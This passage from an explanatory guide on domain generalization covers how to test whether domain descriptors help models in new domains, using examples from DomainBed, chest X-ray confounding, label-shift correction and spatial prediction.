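Both 2025 studies of inoculation prompting tested only fine-tuning on example answers, though Tan and colleagues cite related work in which a similar method helped in reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two settings that the protection weakens with longer training. They suggest that further training may change how the model understands the instruction, so that it no longer accounts for the unwanted habit.

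## Testing whether the description caused the gain

A conditioned model can outperform a pooled one even if its descriptor is useless in new domains. The conditioned model may have recognised domains from the training data, had better settings or a larger network, or done unusually well in one test domain. The steps below rule out these explanations in order.

### Split the data by domain

Developers should start by setting aside whole domains for testing. If they instead split each domain's examples between training and testing, they measure only how well the model predicts in domains it was trained on, which can be misleading. On the sentiment data, using both of Deng and colleagues' annotator vectors together raised accuracy by 17.5 points when the same people supplied the training and test labels, but lowered it by 6 points, from 43.9% to 37.9%, with new annotators.

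Setting aside domains for testing isn't enough if the same items appear in several of them. In Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each domain is an angle of rotation. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a model has already seen each test digit at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as a leak of test data and gives each angle its own digits. Similarly, if a patient has scans at both a training hospital and a test hospital, developers should remove that patient from one hospital's data.

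### Tune without the test domain

Developers also have to choose settings, such as the learning rate. If they choose the settings that work best in the test domain, they have used that domain's labels to build the model, and the result no longer measures performance in a new domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on Colored MNIST show how much this matters. In this dataset, a digit's colour helps predict its label, but the relation between the two changes from domain to domain. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a pooled model and of invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for training invariant models, under three ways of choosing the settings.

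| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled model | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a large advantage only when the researchers use labels from the test domain to choose settings, so users without those labels could not obtain it.

Some recent papers still report results with settings chosen on data from the test domain. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) does this, but it allows every method only 20 combinations of settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise, which makes the comparison fairer. Its accuracies may still be higher than the methods would reach in a domain that has no labels.

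The safest way to choose settings for a conditioned model is to hold out each training domain in turn, pick the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and then retrain on all the training domains. Choosing settings on unused examples from known domains would favour models that merely recognise those domains, such as the ones with annotator vectors.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did get better results by tuning on unused examples from the training domains. Their pooled model averaged 67.0% over seven datasets this way, compared with 63.8% when they tuned on held-out training domains. However, about four fifths of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for tuning leaves one for training. Their models also received no descriptors, so there was no risk that a model would recognise a known domain from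 its descriptor.

### Compare with three other models

The pooled model used for comparison should have the same architecture, training data and amount of tuning as the conditioned one. Otherwise, a better network can produce a gain that is wrongly attributed to the descriptor. In the review experiment by Zhu and colleagues, changing the language model raised the accuracy of a pooled linear classifier from 67.4% to 72.1%. Adding the reviewer's other texts raised accuracy by only about one percentage point with either language model. A simple way to match the architecture is to train a second copy of the conditioned model that receives the "unknown" marker for every example.

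Developers should also train a model on shuffled descriptors, where each example gets the descriptor of a randomly chosen domain. If this model beats the pooled one, the extra inputs or parameters help by themselves. Developers can attribute a gain to the information in the descriptor only if the conditioned model beats both.

The shuffling has to happen in both training and testing. In the earlier example with two clinics, the pooled model's error is 25% and the conditioned model's is 15%. If developers train with the right clinic names and assign random names only in the test, the error rises to 30% because the model relies on names that are now often wrong. The gain then appears to be 15 points. If the names are also random in training, a well-trained model ignores them and its error is 25%, which gives the correct gain of 10 points. The same exaggeration appeared when Dubey and colleagues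 gave their model the vector of a random country, which lowered accuracy by about twice as much as the right vector had raised it.

A different kind of shuffle, in which developers permanently exchange descriptors between domains, can show whether a model uses descriptors only to recognise domains. In the annotator experiment, each annotator would always have another's profile, so the profiles would still distinguish people but no longer describe the right ones. If BERT, retrained on the exchanged profiles, still reached about 90%, it would probably be recognising individuals. A large fall would suggest that it had learned something from what similar people have in common. Zhu and colleagues report no test with shuffled profiles. The ICRM model trained on mixed domains is a related control.

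The last comparison is with an oracle model. Without this comparison, developers may conclude that domains don't differ when the real problem is a weak descriptor. In the example with a 90% accurate register, the oracle shows that a better descriptor could lower the error by at most another 3 points. An oracle that uses identifiers has no trained values for a held-out domain, so developers can either test it on new examples from the training domains or train it on part of the held-out domain's labelled data and test it on the rest.

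### Report the average, the worst domain and the uncertainty

An average can hide poor performance in some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two predictors. The first has an error of 30% in every domain, and the second has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 50% in the rest. Ordinary pooled training selects the second because its average error is 25%, but users who need acceptable results in every domain would prefer the first.

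The uncertainty should reflect the choice of test domains as well as random variation in training. For each held-out domain, developers can subtract the pooled model's accuracy from the conditioned model's. If these differences have a standard deviation s over N domains, the standard error of their average is

SE = s / √N.

In the PACS experiment by Zhu and colleagues, describing the image style raised the average accuracy of the small DINOv2 network by 1.4 points. The gains were 4.2 points for photographs, 0.6 for sketches, 0.5 for art paintings and 0.3 for cartoons. The standard error of the average gain is 0.9 points, and with only four styles the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 4.4. This interval is approximate because the four tests share much of their training data. Zhu and colleagues report both average accuracies with an uncertainty of ± 0.0 because their training procedure always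 gives the same classifier, so that figure doesn't measure how the gain would vary with other styles.

Results for the worst domain are unreliable when a dataset has only a few domains. For this reason, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports only average accuracy on five common image datasets, which have four or six domains each.

The Amazon test data have 1,334 reviewers but an average of only 75 reviews each. Predicting one more of 75 ratings correctly raises a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, as much as the whole gain that Zhu and colleagues found at the 10th percentile. If the model's true accuracy for a reviewer is 73%, its measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere from 63% to 83% by chance. Reliable results for the worst domains therefore require many domains and many test examples in each.

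### The five-model test

These comparisons show whether a descriptor helped. If it did not, Müller and colleagues offer a way to find out why when the descriptor is a context set. They train five models:

| What the model predicts | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Label | The input |
| Label | The input and a context set |
| Label | The input and the true domain |
| Domain | The input |
| Domain | The input and a context set |

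Three comparisons between these models test the criteria described earlier. Comparing the label predictions with and without context shows whether context helps. Comparing the pooled model with the one that receives the true domain shows whether knowing the domain could help. Comparing the two domain predictors shows whether context reveals anything about the domain that a single input does not.

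If M is a model's score, with higher values better, the relative improvement is

(M_extra − M_input) / |M_input|,

where M_input is the score with the input alone and M_extra is the score with the additional information. Müller and colleagues write the formula without the absolute value. But for regression they use the negative squared error as the score, and an improvement would then give a negative number.

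The results can point to different remedies:

| Context helps predict the domain | True domain helps predict the label | Likely explanation if context does not improve the label prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either one input already reveals the domain, or the context sets of different domains look alike |
| Yes | No | The domain has no bearing on the label once the input is known |
| Yes | Yes | Context separates the wrong domains, or the model has not learned to use it |

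Context may fail to improve predictions of the domain for two reasons. If the predictors with and without context are both nearly perfect, a single input is enough to identify the domain. If both are poor, neither the input nor the context identifies it well, and developers should look for metadata that separate the domains, such as the name of a clinic.

### Data where the trend reverses

Müller and colleagues first applied the test to the five overlapping groups described earlier, whose merged data show Simpson's paradox. A simplified version shows why context helps. Suppose that the groups have average x values μ of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, that x has a variance of 1 within each group, and that

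y = x − 2μ.

Within a group, y rises by 1 for every unit of x. The best single line through all groups falls by 0.78 per unit and has a mean squared error of 3.56. A linear model that also receives the average of 32 context inputs can use the formula for y directly. Its mean squared error is about 0.125, which comes from the random error in the average.

Each group had 10,000 points, and the researchers held out one group at a time. They trained five models with five held-out groups and five random splits of the data, which made 125 training runs. Context helped the linear models in both the held-out group and the known ones, and giving them the true group helped slightly more, as expected. Context improved the domain predictor's accuracy by only 10% to 17% in relative terms, because a single point was usually enough to identify the group.

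Non-linear models were less reliable, sometimes failing when the held-out group was at one end of the row and they had to extrapolate. Passing the test in known domains therefore does not guarantee a gain in a new one.

Context also greatly improved predictions on artificial images of squares and circles, in both known and held-out domains. The task was to predict an object's size, defined as its visible size plus a constant that differed between domains. Because the background colours of the four domains overlapped, the domain could be identified from a single image only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with at least 98% for a set of 128 images.

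### Two image collections without a gain

Context did not improve predictions on PACS, where one image already reveals the style, or on OfficeHome, where the domain does not help to identify the object. On PACS, giving the model the true style did not improve label predictions either.

The paper gives opposite explanations for OfficeHome in its main text and in the figure caption. According to the main text, context provides no information about the domain, but the domain does provide information about the label. The caption has this the other way around, and it is right, because context clearly improved the domain predictions and, as noted in the main text, the true domain brought no benefit. Other captions in the paper also swap the numbers of these two comparisons, so the descriptions of the models are a more reliable guide.

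Even the true domain does not help on OfficeHome, so developers have no reason to look for a better descriptor there, as they might if the main text were right. This result depends on the image features, however. Müller and colleagues used fixed CLIP features, which make both tasks fairly easy, and tuned the models very little. A weaker network might still benefit from being given the domain.

### How a poor fit can mislead the test

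The five-model test assumes that every model is close to the best possible. If the pooled model is too simple, the domain can seem useful when it isn't, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier with a single threshold. Developers should therefore make the pooled model more flexible until its error on new data stops falling, and only then measure the gain.

A poorly fitted oracle can cause the opposite mistake. BERT's accuracy on known annotators fell when Deng and colleagues wrote each annotator's identifier into the text, but rose greatly when they used a learned vector for each annotator. Someone who treated the first model as an oracle would wrongly conclude that the annotator's identity doesn't matter.

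The theorem by Müller and colleagues can help detect such failures. When a context set identifies the domain with certainty, it should improve label prediction if the true domain does. If it doesn't, the context model probably needs more data, more training or a different architecture. If the context model has clearly lower cross-entropy than the oracle on the same test data, the oracle is poorly fitted or the context contains information that it shouldn't, such as labels.

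### What DomainBed compared

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz created a test suite called DomainBed because earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and tuning. In the 2020 version, they compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They also repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, to check that a method's good result was not due to a lucky search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

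The table shows the average accuracy in per cent over all seven datasets.

| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled model | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Training domains held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No method improved on the pooled model's average by more than one point. The pooled model also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute these gains to a larger network, random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They note that competing methods might benefit from the same changes.

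Later studies support their conclusion about weak baselines. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Teterwak and colleagues, in which a better-tuned pooled model outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing. It extends DomainBed's approach to models that combine several types of input, comparing nine methods on six datasets with the same networks, data splits and rules for choosing settings.

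### Could these datasets have shown a benefit?

All nine methods in the original DomainBed comparison predict from the input alone, but a later version had 14 methods. The list in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) includes ARM and MTL (the marginal transfer learning of Blanchard and colleagues), which both use unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Even so, according to the 2021 paper that Zhu and colleagues quote, no method beat the pooled model by more than 1%.

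This is weak evidence against using context, because most of the datasets gave it little chance to help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that, except in Colored MNIST, the domain "likely bears no information about the true image-to-label mapping". If they are right, even a perfect descriptor could not improve the best possible prediction on the other six datasets.

Colored MNIST has posterior drift, and a model can detect it from unlabelled images. In the version that Müller and colleagues describe, the digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Colour and shape therefore indicate the same label in 70%, 65% and 30% of images, and a model could measure these percentages without labels. But with one domain set aside for testing, the model has only two from which to learn how this percentage relates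 to the way colour predicts the label. So a failure on Colored MNIST doesn't show that context would fail with hundreds of domains.

Newer collections cover more kinds of shift, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes two of them, WILDS and NICO++. WILDS has ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite images and tissue slides. NICO++ has 200,000 images and separate measures for changes in the inputs and changes in how the inputs relate to the labels. These measures showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The Amazon reviews in WILDS are better than PACS for testing descriptors because the training data comes from more than a thousand reviewers, who may rate similar texts differently.

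Before comparing descriptors on a dataset, researchers can check whether a well-fitted oracle does better than a well-fitted pooled model. If it does not, they cannot use the dataset to tell a good descriptor from a useless one. If it does, the dataset still needs enough domains for a model to learn how the descriptor relates to the labels.

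## How conditioned models fail in new domains and how to catch it

A conditioned model can beat a pooled one on average and still do worse in a particular new domain. The new domain's descriptor may resemble that of a domain with a different disease rate, or lie outside the range in the training data. The descriptor may also be wrong or missing, or its meaning may have changed since training.

### A descriptor that stands in for the disease rate

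Suppose clinics 1 and 2 supply equal numbers of patients for training. In clinic 1, 80% of patients have a disease, and in clinic 2, 20% do. A test finding halves the odds of disease at both. For a patient with the finding, the odds fall from 4 to 2 at clinic 1, a probability of 67%, and from 1/4 to 1/8 at clinic 2, a probability of 11%. A pooled model starts from the overall rate of 50% and estimates 33% at either clinic.

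A third clinic then starts using the model. Its disease rate is 20%, but its descriptor resembles clinic 1's, perhaps because both use the same brand of scanner. For a patient with the finding, the conditioned model estimates a 67% chance of disease, but the correct figure is 11%. The pooled model's 33% is also too high, but much closer. If each model predicts the more probable label, the conditioned model is wrong for 89% of the new clinic's patients with the finding, and the pooled model for 11%.

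The finding has the same effect on the odds of disease at all three clinics. The mistake comes from the brand, because the only training clinic that had it also had a high disease rate. More training clinics with that brand would show how much disease rates vary among them. A very detailed descriptor makes the problem worse if it mainly identifies individual training domains, as the annotator profiles may have done.

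### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar problem in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The table gives the ROC-AUC (AUC), the ranking measure used earlier for the drug data.

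| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH merged | Mount Sinai alone | NIH alone | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their merged test data, but only 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other. Ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the merged data, so much of the 0.931 reflects the difference between the hospitals. Developers can check their own models for this by computing the AUC within each domain as well as on the merged data, since knowing the hospital alone cannot help to rank patients within it.

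Networks trained on either hospital alone scored below 0.815 in Indiana, so the jointly trained network's fall from 0.931 to that score doesn't show that training on both hospitals did harm. In a second, more informative experiment, Zech and colleagues drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

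| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals merged | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal rates raised the AUC at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because that collection has only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the equal rates (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unequal ones (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. But all four unequal divisions had a lower AUC there than the equal one.

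A wrong disease rate alone cannot explain the lower AUC, because multiplying every patient's odds by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged. The networks may have learned less about pneumonia when the hospital predicted it so well, or some Indiana X-rays may have looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did.

These networks did not receive the hospital as an input, but they could infer it from the image. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pooled models can therefore fail in this way too, but a descriptor makes the hospital available even when the image does not reveal it.

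Later studies found better results at outside hospitals. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight models trained at Stanford on 420 chest X-rays from another institution, and the models did as well as radiologists or better. The paper suggests that larger and better datasets may explain the difference from the earlier result. Another possible reason is that a model trained on data from one hospital has no differences between hospitals to exploit. *CheXpedition* (2020) also found that existing models may work at new institutions, but warned that its results do not guarantee this.

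### Correcting the rate from unlabelled inputs

If only the disease rate differs, users can correct the model's estimate without retraining it. They divide out the rate that the model associates with the descriptor and put in the new one:

P_new(y | x) ∝ P(y | x, m) / P(y | m) · P_new(y).

At the third clinic, the model gives odds of 2. Dividing these by clinic 1's odds of 4 gives 1/2, the effect of the finding. Multiplying 1/2 by the new clinic's odds of 1/4 gives odds of 1/8, or a probability of about 11%.

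The correction assumes *label shift*, where label frequencies change between domains but the inputs for a given label follow the same distribution. *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (2022) describes this shift as especially common in medical imaging, where the disease often causes what the image shows.

We can work out the new disease rate from unlabelled inputs. Suppose that 30% of patients with the disease have the finding and 60% of patients without the disease do, so the finding halves the odds of disease, as before. At a disease rate of 80%, 36% of all patients have the finding, and at 20%, 54% do. If 54% of the third clinic's patients have it, the disease rate there must be 20%.

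For images, developers can use the *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the disease rate, computes each patient's probability of disease, takes the average as the new rate and repeats. In the example, starting at 80% gives 76% after one round, and later rounds approach 20%. EM needs accurate probabilities from the model, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first calibrates them on held-out training data. A newer method, LEIP, was more accurate than EM in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), though only on two standard collections of small images.

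*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi et al., 2022) extends the correction to a second variable z, such as a patient's demographic group, whose relation to the disease differs between hospitals. The model predicts the disease and z together from the input. EM then estimates how common each combination of the two is at the new hospital, and the correction uses these frequencies. The method needs z for the training data but not for new patients.

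They tested this on coloured digits and chest X-rays while varying the correlation between y and z in the new data. An uncorrected model got worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the performance of invariant models stayed about level. The corrected models outperformed the invariant ones, most clearly when the correlation was strongly positive or negative, because z then helps predict y once the model accounts for the correlation's direction.

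The correction can mislead when domains differ in more than their rates. In the earlier example, half of the patients at each clinic have the finding, but the disease rate is 50% at A and 20% at B. A model trained at A would therefore estimate a rate of 50% for B. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) says the effect of such departures from label shift has been studied far too little, so it compares methods on hundreds of pairs of datasets.

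### Map coordinates outside the sampled area

Environmental scientists often predict a map from measurements at a limited number of places. Many give the model each place's coordinates, which act as a domain descriptor when the measurements come in clusters. Unlike a clinic's name, coordinates have the same meaning everywhere, but a new area can lie outside the range the model was trained on.

In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) mapped ten types of land cover around a German forest. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were colours and textures from an aerial photograph, the shape of the terrain, elevation, latitude and longitude. They trained it on about 185,000 pixels from areas they had outlined by hand.

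The model was tested on randomly chosen pixels and then on whole blocks of land left out of training. The table shows kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect classification.

| Inputs | Random pixels | New blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Chosen by tests on random pixels | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chosen by tests on new blocks | 0.87 | 0.56 |

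The inputs chosen on random pixels were only latitude, longitude, elevation and slope direction. These were nearly enough to look up the outlined area a pixel belonged to, but almost useless elsewhere. The set chosen on new blocks left out the coordinates and elevation.

Removing these inputs from the full set raised kappa on new blocks only from 0.55 to 0.56. The coordinates therefore explain little of the fall from 0.99, much of which probably occurred because neighbouring pixels look alike. Removing the inputs changed the map more than the score. With all the inputs, the predicted map had straight boundaries that were not in the photograph, and it showed low-lying fields as water. Both errors disappeared when the model relied on colours, textures and slope.

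Decision trees are especially poor at extrapolating. Suppose all training places lie between 8 and 9 degrees east and a tree has the rule "longitude above 8.9". Every place further east falls into the same group, whether it is one kilometre away or a thousand. A linear model would extend the trend instead, but nothing in the training data shows that the trend continues.

Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, tested this more systematically with 12,800 random forests on simulated landscapes. They compared models without location inputs to models that also received coordinates or distances to fixed points. In a separate area with no training data, the models without location inputs always did better. Yet the models with location inputs often did better when tested on randomly chosen training points.

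Location helped within the sampled area when the training points were spread evenly or at random and the other inputs left out important influences on the outcome. Weather stations cover Spain well, for example, and a model of air temperature there that received only elevation and location did almost as well as one with a full set of inputs. Air-pollution stations are clustered, and location inputs appeared to help the pollution model in random tests but not in tests that imitated prediction at new places.

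Leaving location out altogether can therefore increase prediction error. In six simulated scenarios in *Spatial prediction of environmental processes using random forests* (2026), the random forest without spatial information had the highest error on average. Adding smooth functions of location improved its predictions in every scenario. Milà and colleagues also got good results from a random forest that models how similarity between places declines with distance. In such a model, a measurement has less influence on predictions for places further away, whereas the rule "longitude above 8.9" applies at any distance.

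Developers can detect the problem before use by choosing test points that are about as far from the training points as the places where they want predictions. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) shows that leaving out large blocks often requires the model to predict further from the training points than it will in use, which can make the errors look too large. There is no settled standard yet, and Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues still list validation among the field's open problems in *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (2026).

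### New mixtures of familiar parts

A model can sometimes handle a descriptor outside the training range using what it has already learned. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every domain is a mixture of the same few basic distributions. Tissue slides from different hospitals, for example, may contain the same kinds of staining in different proportions. The method learns a representation of each basic distribution and a predictor for it, then weights the predictors by how closely a new input resembles each distribution.

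Suppose the share of slides with dark staining was 30% at one training hospital and 60% at another, and is 90% at a new one. No average of the two training hospitals gives 90%, but the model has seen slides with and without dark staining and may predict well. If the new hospital uses a third kind of stain, no mixture of the known kinds describes its slides. Developers should therefore check whether a new domain contains new kinds of input, as well as new proportions of known kinds.

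### Detecting an unfamiliar domain and switching models

Müller and colleagues use the summary h(S) of a context set to detect unfamiliar domains. The method has three steps:

1. Compute summaries for many context sets from the training domains and store them.
2. Take other context sets from the same domains and measure how far each summary lies from its five nearest stored neighbours. Set a threshold that 95% of these distances do not exceed.
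3. In use, treat a context set as unfamiliar if its distance is above the threshold.

The test used Colored MNIST and held out the domain where colour usually indicates the wrong label. A plain model, which sees only the image, made the predictions for familiar context sets, and an invariant model that relied on the digit's shape made them for unfamiliar ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

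| Model | Known domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Invariant model | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on the context set | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on a single image | 84.0 | 14.0 |
| Best possible | 85.0 | 75.0 |

Switching kept almost all of the plain model's accuracy in known domains and matched the invariant model's accuracy in the new one. The small loss in known domains is about what we would expect from the threshold. If the invariant model handles 5% of familiar cases by mistake, the expected accuracy is 0.95 × 84.6 + 0.05 × 72.8 = 84.0%.

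A single image was not enough to detect the change. The method's 14.0% accuracy in the new domain implies that it switched for only about 6% of the images, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. The domains differ only in how often colour and shape agree. Each context set had 1,024 images, which was enough to measure that frequency to within a few percentage points. A clinic that sees ten patients a day would need over three months to collect that many images.

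The experiment also relied on a good invariant model, which Müller and colleagues trained on a special version of the data in which colour had no relation to the label. Developers rarely have such data, and invariant risk minimization is not an easy substitute, as its DomainBed results showed. Without an invariant model, a system can switch to a pooled model, request labels or decline to predict. Switching to a pooled model would not have helped with the coloured digits, because the plain model was already a pooled model.

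The researchers also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, with each season as a domain. They trained on spring, summer and autumn and held out winter. The table gives mean squared errors for the square root of the rental count. The last column gives the AUC for telling winter from the known seasons.

| Model | Error, known seasons | Error, winter | Detection of winter |
|---|---|---|---|
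| Without context | 2.21 | 6.08 | 58.2% |
| With context | 2.09 | 5.7 | 100% |

The distance of the context summary separated winter perfectly from the known seasons, but the conditioned model's error was still 2.7 times as high in winter as in those seasons. Detecting a new season doesn't give the model any information about how winter weather affects cycling. Users could decline to predict until they have some winter data to refit the model.

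A domain can also lie far from all the training domains and still be predictable, for example under ICRM's closeness condition. And a distance check can't detect descriptors that are familiar but misleading. The third clinic would pass a check on its scanner brand because the brand is familiar.

### Wrong and missing descriptors

Domain labels contain errors even in carefully prepared data. Zech and colleagues checked chest X-rays by hand and found that front and side views were labelled inconsistently in two of their three collections. They labelled 892 X-rays themselves and trained a network to recognise the view. It was right for 289 of 292 test images, so they used its output to select the frontal X-rays.

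Developers can also find wrong domain descriptors by training a classifier to recognise the domain from the input and looking for cases where it disagrees with the record. Suppose that 1% of the hospital names in the records are wrong. If the classifier errs on 0.05% of X-rays, its error rate on those from NIH, about 95% of the disagreements are wrong records. If it errs on 4.4%, its rate on those from Indiana, only about 18% are, so someone has to check many correct records to find the wrong ones.

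This check works best when the input reveals the domain, which is also when the descriptor adds least. If single inputs do not reveal the domain, developers can compare a whole batch with the training data for the recorded domain. For example, 54% of patients at clinic 2 should have the finding. If only 36% of patients in a batch recorded as clinic 2 have it, the batch may come from clinic 1.

Developers can also train the model on records with errors, as long as errors are as common in training as in use. If 10% of the patients recorded at clinic 1 really come from clinic 2, the disease rate among patients with that record is 74% instead of 80%. The best estimate for a patient with the finding then falls from 67% to 59%. A model trained on perfect records would still estimate 67% and be too confident.

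Missing descriptors are easier to notice. About 7% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had no record of whether they came from a portable machine. A model trained with some descriptors hidden can handle such cases if the software doesn't fill the gap with a default value, such as the most common scanner. Sun and colleagues' method avoids the problem for new patients because it infers z from the input.

### Descriptors whose meaning changes

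A correct descriptor can mislead a model if the domain has changed since training. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* gives the example of a classifier trained before an outbreak and used during it. If an outbreak raises the disease rate at clinic 2 from 20% to 80%, the clinic's name stays the same, so the model still estimates an 11% chance of disease for patients with the finding, although the correct estimate is now 67%.

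The link between equipment and disease rate can also change. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was present in 32.8% of the emergency department's X-rays and 41.1% of those from the wards. If the hospital swapped the scanners between the two, a model that had learned to associate each manufacturer with a pneumonia rate would overestimate pneumonia in emergency patients and underestimate it on the wards.

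Developers can detect such changes by comparing recent inputs with the training inputs that had the same descriptor. During the outbreak, the share of clinic 2's patients with the finding would fall from 54% to 36%. With 400 patients a month, random variation in this share is about 2.5 percentage points, so the fall would be obvious. The distance check described above could miss it, because clinic 2 would now resemble clinic 1, which is in the training data.

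If only the disease rate has changed, EM can estimate the new rate and the same correction applies. But a hospital might adopt stricter criteria for a diagnosis while its patients and scans stay the same. Developers cannot detect this from unlabelled inputs, so they also need labels for a small random sample of recent cases. Among 50 patients with the finding, about 6 should have the disease if the figure for this group is still 11%, and about 33 if it has risen to 67%.

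Adding the date to the descriptor lets the model learn how domains changed during the training period. But future dates fall outside the training range, so the model has to extrapolate, as it does with map coordinates in a new area. A random forest treats all future dates like the last ones in its training data. Recent inputs and labels are a safer guide than the date to what a descriptor means now.
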